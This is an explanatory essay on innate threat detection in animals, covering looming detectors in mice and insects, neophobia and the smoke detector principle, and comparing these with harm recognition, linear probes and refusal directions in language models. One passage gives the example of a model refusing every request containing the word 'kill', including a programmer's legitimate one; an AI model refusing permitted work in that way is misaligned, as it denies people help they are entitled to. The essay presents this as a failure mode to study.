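# What innate threat detection in animals suggests for learned harm avoidance

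## What innate threat detection is and why it is compared with AI

Innate threat detection is an animal's ability to recognise a danger it has never met and defend itself at the first encounter. Biologists call an animal with no experience of a threat *naive* to it. A laboratory mouse that has never seen a hawk will run for shelter or freeze when a dark disk expands on a screen above its cage. The disk imitates *looming*, the rapid growth of an object's image on the eye as the object approaches on a collision course. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* reports that the same test works in zebrafish and locusts. Laboratory mice also show fear-like responses to the smell of cats, although their line has not met a cat for hundreds of generations, according to *Predator-secreted sulfolipids induce defensive responses in C. elegans*.

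An animal that learns about predators only from attacks may not survive the first one. Ecologists call a failure to recognise and respond to a predator *prey naiveté*. *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* gives invasive predators as a strong example, because they share no evolutionary history with their prey and eat more of them. Prey that survive often need only a single attack, or the sight or smell of an attack on a neighbour, to learn, according to *Predator metamorphosis and its consequence for prey risk assessment*.

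Developers of AI systems face a similar problem, because their systems must also respond correctly the first time they encounter something new. Developers train a system on examples of harmful requests or hazardous situations, but after release it encounters others that nobody thought to include. The parallel is imperfect, since a mouse suffers the consequences of its own mistakes, while an AI system's mistakes usually harm someone else.

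That resemblance has made brains attractive as models. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap from researchers at Princeton, MIT, the Allen Institute and elsewhere, observes that humans "perform robustly even under conditions that deviate significantly from prior experiences", and proposes that engineers look for the reasons in the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. An earlier robotics paper, *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (2017), takes as its model the cues animals use to judge a predator, such as its size, approach velocity, sounds and weaponry.

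Both are proposals about what to build. Whether existing AI systems already do something comparable is a separate question, and an easier one to answer. Animals handle many first encounters with danger by responding to a property that many dangers share, without identifying the specific danger. A language model might recognise an unfamiliar harm through such a property, or only through its resemblance to training examples, and experiments can help determine which.

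### Ways to get the first response right

The most direct solution is a built-in detector for a simple cue. A mouse's looming detector responds to anything overhead that is getting larger quickly, whether or not it is a hawk. This works because enough of those things are dangerous. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) describes innate fears as cognitive "shortcuts" and stresses their imprecision. An animal with no information about the world is safer being wary of every long, slithering creature than fearing one venomous species. However, such a detector also responds to harmless things that carry the cue and misses dangers that lack it.

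*Prepared learning* is learning that is faster or longer-lasting for some pairings of cue and harm than for others because evolution has favoured those pairings. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), gives snakes and spiders as examples of cues that quickly come to arouse fear. An animal with only prepared learning may approach its first snake calmly, because it inherits a readiness to learn the fear from very little evidence. Preparedness therefore helps with a first encounter mainly when the animal can get that evidence safely, for instance from a companion's alarm.

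Animals can also extend a learned fear to new cues that resemble the original or belong to the same category, which is called *fear generalization*. In an example from Dorfman and colleagues, an animal poisoned by food A may then avoid a somewhat similar food B. Generalization is flexible and requires little new learning, but it easily goes wrong. Many prey species can learn to recognize a predator from one bad experience. *The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators* treats this efficiency as a paradox, because prey that learn so readily must often learn to fear harmless species too, and then waste time and energy on them.

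*Neophobia*, the avoidance of things because they are unfamiliar, is cruder still. Researchers usually measure it by how long an animal takes to approach a new object or food compared with a familiar one, as *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* does. A neophobic fish can avoid a new predator without any information about it. But it also misses new sources of food and has less time for courtship or defending its territory, as *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses* describes for guppies.

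Dorfman and colleagues doubt that neophobia is a separate mechanism, because they think no stimulus is ever wholly new to the animal that perceives it. They argue that the brain places every stimulus somewhere on a scale of similarity to past experience, much as people see faces and moths in the meaningless blots of a Rorschach test. Neophobia would then result from fear generalization, innate fear and extinction (actively learning that a cue is safe) acting together.

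Whatever the mechanism behind neophobia, the avoidance of anything new, experimenters have to control for it, because an animal that avoids everything new will appear to recognise every new predator. They can do this by also presenting something harmless that is equally new. In *Parents know best*, researchers exposed damselfish embryos to the smells of a predatory fish and a herbivore, both unfamiliar, and the embryos' heart rate rose significantly more for the predator. This counts against neophobia as the explanation, but it doesn't show what the embryos detected. The researchers suggest it may have been a simple chemical cue, a digestive product that fish-eaters release after eating similar prey.

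### What "innate" means

The embryos had never met the predators, so their response was *innate* in the sense that an experiment can support. In this sense, a response is innate when it appears without previous experience of the thing that triggers it. This does not imply that genes alone produce the response or that nothing can change it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts how biologists learned this through a long dispute. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), relied on the *deprivation experiment*, in which the experimenter raises an animal without any opportunity to learn a behaviour and then tests for it. If a songbird grows up without hearing its own species and still sings the right song, the song counts as innate. In 1953 the American psychologist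 Daniel Lehrman objected that such an experiment rules out only the experiences it withholds. A bird raised away from its own kind still experiences light, food, warmth and the sound of its own voice. Tinbergen came to agree, and wrote in 1963 that "the conclusion can only be formulated correctly in negative terms", as a statement of which part of the environment had no influence.

Lorenz kept the word "innate" but applied it to information instead of behaviour. A labourer develops calluses where the skin of the palms has rubbed. Ostriches are born with calluses where their skin will later meet pressure, so the information about where to put them must have come from their ancestors through natural selection. On this account, a trait is innate to the extent that inherited information explains its fit to the environment.

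Experience can shape an innate defensive response, as work on looming in young mice shows. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, kept one group in darkness for a week, starting three weeks after birth, and a second group in identical boxes with normal lighting. None of the mice had seen a looming disk before the test. Those from the lit boxes escaped to the shelter on 54% of presentations and froze on 7.5%, while those from the dark boxes escaped on 22% and froze on 30%. Both groups responded to a threat that was new to them, so the response was innate, but a week of ordinary visual experience strongly affected whether they fled or froze.

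Philosophers still argue over whether the concept is worth keeping. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* argues that it is highly unreliable to infer from a trait's being an adaptation that its development does not depend on learning. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, defend the distinction by treating a trait as innate to the degree that factors intrinsic to the organism at its origin cause it. For threat detection, the narrow, negative definition is mostly sufficient, but "without previous experience" refers only to the individual's own experience. The damselfish researchers also found signs that effects passed down from the parents strengthen an embryo's recognition of predators.

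### Defensive behaviour and the brain

Rodents, the usual subjects, have a small set of defences. *Freezing* is a sudden, sustained immobility, and *flight* is a fast run, to a shelter if there is one. *Risk assessment* is a response to ambiguous evidence, such as a trace of predator odour, in which the animal crouches, scans, stretches its body towards the source and retreats. *The neural circuits of innate fear* (Silva, Gross and Gräff, 2016) notes that rodents prefer flight to freezing when an escape route is available. The choice also depends on how close the danger is. *Anxiety, fear, panic* (Hoffman, Trott and colleagues, 2022) summarises the *predatory imminence* account, in which an animal explores cautiously while a predator is only a possibility, freezes once it has detected one, and bursts into violent activity at the moment of contact. So an experimenter who scores only running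 will miss an animal that recognised the threat and froze.

Three brain structures recur in this research. The *superior colliculus*, called the optic tectum in fish, frogs and birds, is a midbrain structure that receives input from the eye and drives fast orienting and defensive behaviour. The *amygdala*, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, attaches emotional significance to events and links neutral cues to harm. The *periaqueductal gray*, further down in the midbrain, organises the defensive response, and Silva and colleagues call it the final common path for defence. Their evidence includes an old finding that damage to the periaqueductal gray abolished the fear responses normally produced by electrically stimulating the amygdala or hypothalamus, while damage to those regions did not abolish responses to stimulating the periaqueductal gray.

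The brain does not seem to have a single place where every threat registers as "danger", which complicates the comparison with AI. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* does describe many senses converging on the amygdala, hypothalamus and neighbouring nuclei, which then hold fairly abstract information about predators or rivals. But Silva and colleagues conclude that in rodents the circuits for predators, aggressive members of the same species and painful stimuli run largely in parallel, though these threats seem to share a system for remembering them. *Refocusing neuroscience* also argues that the mapping between circuits and behaviours is many-to-many, so the one-line descriptions of circuits above are useful for following experiments, such as those on the pathways that detect looming, but are too simple to serve as a theory of the brain.

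### The smoke detector principle

Any detector that works from uncertain cues will sometimes miss real dangers and raise *false alarms*, which are defensive responses (or, in an AI system, refusals) when there is no real danger. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose that responding costs an amount *c*, whether or not the danger is real, and averts a loss *L* if it is. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given the cue. An animal that responds pays *c*. An animal that ignores the cue pays *L* with probability *p*, an average of *pL*. Responding is the cheaper policy when *c* is less than *pL*, that is, when

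$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

With *c* = 1 and *L* = 100, the threshold is 1%. An animal that flees from a hundred cues at that threshold will, on average, flee from nothing 99 times. It uses 100 units in total and averts one loss of 100, so it breaks even, and fleeing is worthwhile whenever a cue makes the threat more likely than 1%. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, works the same example in calories, where fleeing takes 100 and a lion attack does harm equal to 10,000. "I could not at first believe my calculations", Nesse says of the result in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*. The principle's name comes from household smoke alarms, which engineers deliberately set to go off over burnt toast. Johnson and co-authors (2013) treat this as a general principle of engineering for cases where the signal is uncertain and a missed fire does far more harm than a needless alarm.

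The figure of 99 in 100 applies only to cues exactly at the threshold, and many cues are stronger than that. In the 2005 paper, Nesse modelled the whole range. Harmless and dangerous noises followed two overlapping bell curves whose averages lay two standard deviations apart, and the loss from a missed danger was 1,000 times the loss from responding. When half of all noises came from real dangers, false alarms made up 50% of responses, compared with 99.9% at the threshold. When only a tenth came from real dangers, the share rose to 89%, and rarity has the same effect on filters for AI systems. Moving the curves four standard deviations apart brought the share down to 65%. Better perception therefore reduces false alarms with little increase in missed dangers.

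The rule measures both losses on one scale and treats them as fixed. It also assumes that the response gives complete protection; if protection is partial, *L* has to stand for the reduction in harm, not the harm itself. Finally, it considers one decision in isolation, which Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, regard as a serious mistake for most animals. Their model animal uses one unit of energy at every step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves run out, and it reproduces when it reaches ten units. As they raised the probability of danger from 5% to 20%, the animal did best by requiring stronger evidence before fleeing, because fleeing only postpones the meal to a time that is just as dangerous. When they added a background risk of death from other causes, the best level of caution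 first rose and then fell as predators became more common.

The inequality is still correct, but this criticism shows that we can't assume *c* and *L* stay constant when the world becomes more dangerous. If the danger is likely to pass soon, or if fleeing does not deplete the animal's reserves, the usual advice to be warier in dangerous places applies again.

Another gap in the rule, which matters more for unfamiliar threats, is that it takes *p* as given. Nesse points out that an animal need not calculate probabilities, only have some system that tracks how likely the danger is. But nothing guarantees that this system is even roughly right about a threat that neither the animal nor its ancestors ever met. If the animal does not recognize the danger, a low threshold will not make it respond.

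### Abstract features and how to test for them

An *abstract feature* is a property shared by many threats that differ in detail. For example, hawks, falling rocks and cars can all be "approaching fast". "Likely to injure someone" is also an abstract feature, but it is much harder to detect. A few operations on an image are enough to detect fast approach, while judging likely injury requires knowledge of what actions lead to.

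Safety researchers tend to define harm in the more demanding way. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a benchmark of hazardous instructions for embodied agents such as robots, defines an instruction as unsafe if the resulting plan contains at least one action likely to do unacceptable damage to a person, an object in the surroundings or the agent itself. Damage is unacceptable if the estimated harm exceeds a threshold set for the person or thing affected. The definition names no specific hazards, such as knives or bleach, so in principle it covers hazards that nobody has listed. Its threshold applies to the severity of the harm, whereas Nesse's applies to the probability of danger.

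Researchers have a fairly standard test for whether a brain or a network *represents* something abstractly in its pattern of activity. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, explain it with berries that vary in colour and shape. Using the activity that berries of one shape evoke, researchers fit a *linear classifier*, a rule that compares a weighted sum of the activity with a cut-off, to separate red from blue. They then apply it, unchanged, to berries of another shape. If it still works, the network represents colour in a way that does not depend on shape. If each unit responds only to a particular combination, such as "red and round", the classifier can do perfectly on the berries used to fit it and fail on the others. In Johnston and Fusi's simulations, networks that learned a single classification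 represented the inputs along only the one dimension that the task required, and abstract structure appeared as the number of tasks grew.

Success on the original cases is therefore weak evidence, and even transfer needs careful checking. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), researchers fitted a classifier to tell left from right using brain activity related to a person's own position in a predator-and-prey game, then applied it to the position of the prey. It carried over to the prey the player had chosen. It also carried over to the prey not chosen, but with its axis inverted, so the unaltered classifier would label left as right.

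### Language models, activations and probes

A *language model* is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can use these roughly as they use recordings from neurons in animal experiments, with the advantage that they can read every one.

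A *linear probe* is a linear classifier of the kind just described, fitted to read one property from activations. A closely related method compares averages. For *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), researchers collected activations at the last token (the last word or word-fragment) of 450 harmful prompts and 450 harmless ones, averaged each set, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length one:

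$$\hat{r} = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The result is a direction in activation space along which harmful and harmless prompts differ, which can be called a *harmfulness direction*. How far a new prompt's activations lie along this direction is a crude measure of how harmful the prompt is.

A direction like this will pick up any difference between the two sets, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections, which differ in phrasing and topic as well as in harm. *Out-of-distribution* testing guards against this. The researcher fits the probe on some kinds of case and tests it on others that are unlike them, just as Johnston and Fusi train on one half of their cases and test on the other. If a probe fitted on requests for weapons also flags an unfamiliar kind of fraud,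 it is detecting something broader than the vocabulary of weapons. The term also applies to an animal that meets something unlike anything that shaped its ancestors or its own learning.

### Recognition and avoidance

*Harm recognition* is representing that something is harmful, and *harm avoidance* is acting on that representation. *Mismatched anti-predator behavioral responses in predator-naïve larval anurans* argues that tadpoles need both an innate ability to recognise a predator and the risk it poses, and an ability to respond in a way that suits the risk. An animal can recognise harm without avoiding it. A damselfish embryo's heart speeds up at the smell of a predator, but the embryo is still inside its egg and cannot swim away. In the model of Trimmer and colleagues, a starving animal forages despite strong signs of danger because it will die if it does not. Rodents adapt their defences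 when a looming disk appears repeatedly without consequence, according to *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning*. This change does not necessarily mean they have stopped seeing the disk.

Animals and models can also avoid threats without recognizing them. A neophobic bird, which avoids anything unfamiliar, keeps away from a new feeding tray as well as a new predator. A language model that refuses every request containing the word "kill" will refuse both a murderer and a programmer who wants to stop a runaway process, so its refusals are not evidence that it has an internal representation of harm to anyone. Conversely, a model's activations may clearly separate harmful from harmless requests even though the model complies with both.

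The field's terminology can blur this distinction. The direction computed from those 900 prompts is called the "refusal direction", but the researchers sorted the prompts by harmfulness, not by whether the model refused them. In a chat model that refuses most harmful requests, the two ways of sorting give nearly the same groups, so a difference of averages cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. An intervention can test whether behaviour changes when an experimenter silences or stimulates particular neurons in an animal, or when a researcher shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction.

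## Experiments on the brain circuits that detect an approaching object

Looming is a convenient cue for studying how the brain produces fear, because a computer screen can reproduce it exactly and on demand. Experimenters can vary the colour, speed or position of an expanding disc one at a time, and can silence or stimulate chosen neurons while the animal watches. Such experiments show how nervous systems compute the abstract feature of fast approach, and how this leads an animal to run, freeze or do nothing.

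### The geometry of looming

Suppose that an object of half-width *l* heads straight for an animal's eye at a constant speed *v*. When *t* seconds remain before contact, the object is a distance *vt* away, and it fills an angle of

$$\theta = 2\arctan\left(\frac{l}{vt}\right)$$

Take an object about the size of a hawk, with *l* = 0.3 m and *v* = 10 m/s, and an animal that reacts when the image reaches 20°. Solving for *t* gives the warning time:

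$$t = \frac{l}{v\tan(\theta/2)} = \frac{0.3}{10 \times 0.176} \approx 0.17\ \text{s}$$

Doubling the object's speed halves the warning time, to about 0.085 seconds. Reacting when the object spans 10° instead of 20° would roughly double the warning time, but it would also cause more false alarms, because more harmless objects reach 10° than 20°.

The formula depends on size and speed only through their ratio *l*/*v*, which is a time (0.03 seconds in this example). A ball 6 cm wide moving at 1 m/s has the same ratio, so it produces the same sequence of images as the hawk from a tenth of the distance, and an animal that relied on the growth of the image in one eye could not tell the two apart.

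The image also grows faster as the object nears. Its angle increases at a rate of

$$\frac{2(l/v)}{t^2 + (l/v)^2}$$

The image of the hawk-sized object grows at 29° per second when 0.34 seconds remain before collision, and at 115° per second when 0.17 seconds remain. A nervous system could react to the image's angular size, its rate of growth, or some combination. *An Angular Acceleration Based Looming Detector for Moving UAVs*, an engineering paper on drones, notes that some pigeon neurons respond to the time left before collision, while certain locust neurons are sensitive to both angular size and rate of growth.

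An approaching object's image grows on the eye even when the object is going to miss. Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions* that the edges of an object on a collision course spread outwards in all directions, whereas opposite edges of a passing object can move in the same direction across the eye.

### Looming detectors in locusts and flies

In locusts, a large neuron called the lobula giant movement detector fires as an object approaches. It passes its impulses one for one to a second neuron, which prepares the hind legs for an escape jump, according to *Visual motion sensitivity in descending neurons in the hoverfly*. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues found that the firing peaks a fixed delay after the image reaches a particular angular size, whatever the object's size and speed. They described the firing rate *f* as the rate of growth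 multiplied by a term that shrinks as the image gets larger:

$$f(t) \propto \dot{\theta}(t-\delta)\, e^{-\alpha\theta(t-\delta)}$$

Here $\dot{\theta}$ is the rate of growth, *δ* is the delay and *α* is a constant. While the object is far away, its accelerating growth drives the firing up. Later the exponential term takes over and brings the firing down again, often before contact. Substituting the geometry above and finding the maximum gives

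$$\tan\left(\frac{\theta_{\text{peak}}}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

This result does not depend on *l* or *v*. With *α* = 5.7, for example, the peak corresponds to an image of 20° whether the object is small and slow or large and fast. The neuron can therefore signal a fixed angular size without measuring distance or speed.

The fruit fly has a more selective detector that works on a different principle. *Ultra-selective looming detection from radial motion opponency* (Klapoetke and colleagues, 2017) describes about 80 neurons of a type called LPLC2. These neurons receive signals in the lobula plate, a four-layered part of the fly's visual system. Each layer carries information about motion in one direction: up, down, forwards or backwards.

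The input branches of an LPLC2 neuron form a cross, with one arm in each layer. Each arm extends in the direction of motion that its layer signals, so the upward arm receives signals about upward motion. A dark disc growing from the centre excites all four arms. Each arm also receives inhibition from neurons that respond to motion in the opposite direction, towards the centre. If the whole scene drifts left because the fly is turning, the motion excites the left arm but inhibits the right one. A shrinking disc produces only inhibition, and a disc that darkens without growing has no moving edges to excite the neuron.

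The researchers tested this account by showing flies separate pieces of the looming pattern. Outward motion along one arm produced a small response, and motion along two arms produced more than the sum of the two. Adding inward motion on the other axis weakened the response, but darkening the same places did not. Directly activating one type of inhibitory neuron did not significantly change the response to a complete looming disc, but it reduced the response to a bar expanding in one direction. The inhibition seems to matter most when the stimulus only partly resembles looming.

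LPLC2 neurons connect directly to the giant fibre, a large neuron that drives the jump muscles. Activating LPLC2 neurons makes a fly jump, and blocking their output makes it jump less often at looming discs. The locust neuron, by contrast, adds up changes in brightness across one enormous set of branches and doesn't need inputs that distinguish directions of motion. So at least two different circuits can detect much the same feature, and a similar response in two species is poor evidence that their circuits work the same way.

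An expanding image can mean that a fly is about to land on a surface, as well as that it is in danger. The hoverfly paper describes two types of looming-sensitive neuron in fruit flies. Activating them makes a standing fly take off and a flying one prepare to land. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* reports that switching off small motion-sensing neurons in tethered fruit flies eliminated both evasive manoeuvres and the leg extension typical of landing. The early part of the circuit therefore detects a geometric pattern, and the fly's response depends partly on what the fly is doing at the time.

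### How mice respond to a dark disc

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, placed mice one at a time in a box with a monitor as its ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. A black disc appeared on a grey background directly above the mouse when it walked into the middle after ten minutes. The disc grew from 2° to 20° in a quarter of a second, stayed at that size for another quarter-second and vanished. The sequence ran 15 times with half-second pauses.

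Most of the first ten mice ran for the nest, and the rest froze. Three started running within 250 milliseconds, before the first disc had finished growing. The researchers point out that this is faster than published reaction times to a painful foot shock, which limits how much processing can take place between the eye and the legs.

Each control display kept some part of the stimulus and removed another. A white disc expanding on grey grew but was not dark. A dimming disc of constant size changed the overall brightness but had no moving edge. A shrinking white disc had dark edges that moved inwards. None of these displays made any mouse in a second group of ten flee within one second, although some went to the nest later in the ten seconds that followed. The same mice saw the dark looming disc last, when any tiring of the response should have weakened its effect, and it still triggered escapes.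 A dark looming disc on a monitor beneath the floor produced none.

The speed of expansion also mattered. Among speeds from 0.35° to 350° per second, only 35° per second produced flight within a second. That figure probably describes the movement of each edge, since a disc that grows from 2° to 20° in a quarter of a second widens at 72° per second, about twice that. If so, the result agrees with *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which measured how fast the whole disc widened and found that mice fled mainly at 57° to 320° per second. Slower discs tended to make them freeze, and discs faster than 453° per second made them rear up on their hind legs and look. The most effective discs grew from 10° to 40°. Yang and colleagues call this combination of sizes and speeds the "alert range".

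The position of the disc also affects the response. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, overhead discs caused escapes in 75% of trials and discs on a side wall in 53%. The typical delay before an escape was 0.45 seconds for overhead discs and 1.8 seconds for side discs. The detector responds most strongly to dark objects of moderate size and speed that approach from above, a description that fits a hunting hawk fairly well.

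### From the eye to flight or freezing

The pathway starts with cells in the retina that respond to darkening. *Off Starburst Amacrine Cells in the Retina Trigger Looming-Evoked Fear Responses* identifies one type that contributes. The signals then travel from the retina to the superior colliculus.

To trace these circuits, researchers rely heavily on *optogenetics*, a technique in which a virus makes chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. Light from an implanted fibre can then switch those neurons on or off, depending on the protein. In *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2015) removed the nest from the box so that mice had no shelter to run to. When a disc loomed overhead, all eight mice in the behavioural test froze, three of them after dashing to a corner. In another group, the researchers used light to switch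 off excitatory neurons in the intermediate layers of the part of the colliculus that covers the upper visual field. These mice froze much less while the light was on, and froze again on the next trial, when it was off.

Activating the same neurons without showing a disc made mice freeze for an average of 57 seconds. Their heart rate fell by about 10%, and afterwards they kept to the corners. If a nest was available, they froze first, then fled into it and stayed for 14 minutes on average. Stimulation that only locked the muscles would probably not make a mouse hide for that long.

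Wei and colleagues traced the signal from the colliculus to the lateral posterior nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, and from there to the amygdala. Neurons in the amygdala responded 6 to 26 milliseconds after the light reached the colliculus. When the researchers temporarily inactivated the amygdala with a drug, stimulating the colliculus no longer caused freezing, but it did again a day later. This route bypasses the visual cortex, so a mouse can respond to looming before the cortex's slower analysis identifies the object, or without that analysis.

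That pathway explains freezing better than it explains running. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed the disc to 58 male mice that had never seen one. Forty-four ran and then froze, and 14 froze immediately. The researchers found two largely separate groups among the collicular neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin. One group projects to the lateral posterior nucleus, and the other to the parabigeminal nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the midbrain.

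Stimulating the pathway to the parabigeminal nucleus made mice run and then freeze, while stimulating the pathway to the lateral posterior nucleus made them freeze immediately. Silencing the parabigeminal nucleus eliminated the run-then-freeze pattern, and silencing the lateral posterior nucleus produced it in every mouse. Making the parabigeminal neurons easier to excite raised the share of mice that ran first from 67% to 100%. The researchers conclude that the two nuclei compete to determine the behaviour.

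Recordings alone would not have revealed this arrangement, because both nuclei responded to the disc, and each responded about the same whether the mouse ran or froze. Those results could also have fit a circuit in which both nuclei contribute equally to both behaviours. Silencing a nucleus shows whether the behaviour depends on it, at least in that setting, and stimulating it shows whether its activity is enough to start the behaviour.

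When Shang and colleagues silenced the parvalbumin neurons in the colliculus, mice ran more slowly and froze less completely, but 17 of 27 still responded first by running, compared with 19 of 27 controls. The neurons are important, as the researchers say, but other cells must carry some of the signal. Activating or silencing a neuron also does not by itself show what it represents. A cell whose activation makes a mouse run could be signalling the presence of a hawk, the presence of something growing, or simply a command to run.

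In anaesthetised mice, the parvalbumin neurons responded most strongly to a virtual football on a collision course with the eye. They began responding at a time before collision that varied with the square root of the ratio of the ball's diameter to its speed. Geometry predicts this relationship if the neurons respond once the ball's image grows at a fixed *rate*, because early in an approach that rate is close to 2(*l*/*v*)/*t*², where *l* is half the ball's diameter, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time left before collision. If the neurons responded once the image reached a fixed size, the time should be proportional to the ratio itself. However, the experiment used only two ball sizes and two speeds, which is too few to establish which variable the neurons use.

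### The threshold between detecting and fleeing

Animals often stay where they are for a while after noticing a predator, an observation that the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* credits to Ydenberg and Dill. In *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018) looked for where in the mouse brain detecting a threat triggers flight.

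The mice escaped more often and more vigorously as the threat became more intense. Excitatory neurons in the deep layers of the colliculus tracked that intensity. Excitatory neurons in the dorsal (upper) periaqueductal gray encoded only the choice to escape and controlled how vigorously the mice fled. The connection from the collicular neurons to the periaqueductal gray neurons was weak and unreliable, but the mice needed it to escape.

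Evans and colleagues propose that the weakness of the connection creates the threshold for escape. A few impulses from the colliculus have too little effect to start an escape. But collicular neurons also excite one another, which keeps them firing, and successive impulses across the connection have a growing effect. Strong, sustained activity therefore makes the mouse run. In this circuit, different neurons carry out at least the simplest forms of harm recognition and harm avoidance, and the first group triggers the second only above an adjustable threshold. This resembles the threshold in the smoke detector principle, although the experiment did not test whether it is set at the level that the losses from fleeing and from being caught would predict.

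Inhibitory neurons can move this threshold. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes some within the periaqueductal gray itself. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* (Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues, 2021) examines others in the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, a mostly inhibitory region that receives input from the eye and projects to the colliculus. In the second study, control mice escaped from a faint looming disc on 37% of trials. Mice escaped on 82% of trials when the researchers suppressed these neurons, and stopped escaping when the researchers stimulated them.

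These inhibitory connections were most active when the mouse was in the shelter, and their activity fell as it moved away. In mice that had already seen a dark disc, their activity was lowest in the part of the box where the disc had appeared. The same image can therefore lead to different behaviour in a safe place and a dangerous one without any change in the detector.

### Selectivity and invariance in the colliculus

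A useful looming detector has to respond to looming anywhere in the view and to little else. These demands conflict to some extent. A neuron with a small *receptive field* (the part of the view it responds to) can analyse local detail but misses events elsewhere, while one that adds up signals from the whole view may lose the detail that distinguishes looming from other changes.

Lee and colleagues (2020, *The sifting of visual information in the superior colliculus*) recorded from hundreds of neurons at once through all layers of the superior colliculus in awake mice. Neurons near the surface, where signals from the retina arrive, had receptive fields 5° to 10° across and responded to growing, shrinking, dimming and moving discs. Many deeper neurons responded strongly to a growing dark disc and much less to a shrinking white one, the two stimuli that Yilmaz and Meister had compared. The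 deeper neurons' receptive fields were at least six times larger in area than those near the surface, and some covered much of one side of the visual field.

Despite these large fields, the deeper neurons responded quickly to a disc at any location, before it had grown to cover more than a few cells of the retina. Lee and colleagues suggest that many local circuits each detect looming in their own small patch and that a deep neuron then pools the results. That would resolve the conflict, because the circuits would detect looming before the pooling.

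The researchers also fitted linear decoders, similar to the linear classifiers described earlier, to the activity of each group. The decoders could easily identify a disc's location from the surface neurons, but much less well from the deep ones. They could detect whether a disc had already appeared at that location from the deep neurons, but barely from the surface ones. As signals move deeper into the colliculus, they lose information about where the disc is, while whether the disc is new becomes easier to decode.

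The abstraction measured in this threat circuit is narrow. The neurons generalise across locations, and the pooling may explain how. Lee and colleagues say that some of the neurons do not respond to displays that share only low-level features with looming, but their displays were checkerboards and simple discs. A deep neuron that does not respond to a shrinking white disc might still respond to a falling leaf.

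### Deer mice and people

Natural selection can change the threshold for escape while leaving the circuit that detects the threat largely unchanged. Baier and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) compared two closely related species of North American deer mice. *Peromyscus maniculatus*, which lives in dense vegetation, mostly darts away from a looming disc, while *Peromyscus polionotus*, which lives in open fields, mostly stops moving. The open-field species can also dart, but it takes a stronger threat to make it do so. The two species also differed in this way when they heard threatening sounds.

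The difference between the species arises in the dorsal periaqueductal gray. The disc activated the superior colliculus in both, so both saw it. In *P. maniculatus*, activity in the dorsal periaqueductal gray rose with running speed, and optogenetic stimulation of its excitatory neurons reliably made the mice dart. In *P. polionotus*, the region stayed largely inactive even when the animals ran, and the same stimulation did not reliably produce darting. A plausible reason for the higher threshold in *P. polionotus* is that running in an open field attracts attention and is unlikely to lead to cover. Under the smoke detector principle, this makes a false alarm more dangerous.

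*Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice* tested the same two species alongside laboratory mice, 106 animals in all, with dark and white looming discs, a dimming disc and a small disc that swept across the ceiling. All three species had a similar set of defensive behaviours, but evolution seems to have changed how readily each species uses them.

Researchers cannot silence neurons this way in people, but they can compare brain activity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention selectively enhances collision sensitivity*, used magnetic resonance imaging to scan 23 adults as they watched a virtual ball approach in three dimensions at 24 metres per second. The ball disappeared 138 milliseconds before it would have arrived. On some trials it was heading for the bridge of the nose, and on others it would have narrowly missed the head. The researchers adjusted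 the near-miss path for each person until that person judged about half of these balls to be hits.

The surface layers of the superior colliculus, the parabigeminal nucleus and part of the amygdala responded more strongly to hits than to near misses. These structures are also part of the mouse circuit. The difference occurred only for balls in the upper half of the view, and only when participants attended to the ball rather than to letters in the centre of the screen.

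The attention result needs caution because an earlier experiment from the same laboratory found nearly the reverse. In that experiment, the colliculus distinguished hits from near misses only when people ignored the ball. Zou and colleagues suspect that the earlier balls, which vanished only 33 milliseconds before contact, pushed the response to attended balls to its maximum. Their own ball was also a mild threat, since its image grew from 0.3° to 1°, far short of the 20° that makes a mouse run. The study supports the existence of a human brain system that is sensitive to collision courses and anatomically similar to the mouse's, but it does not show that activity in this system causes fear.

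### How experience changes the response

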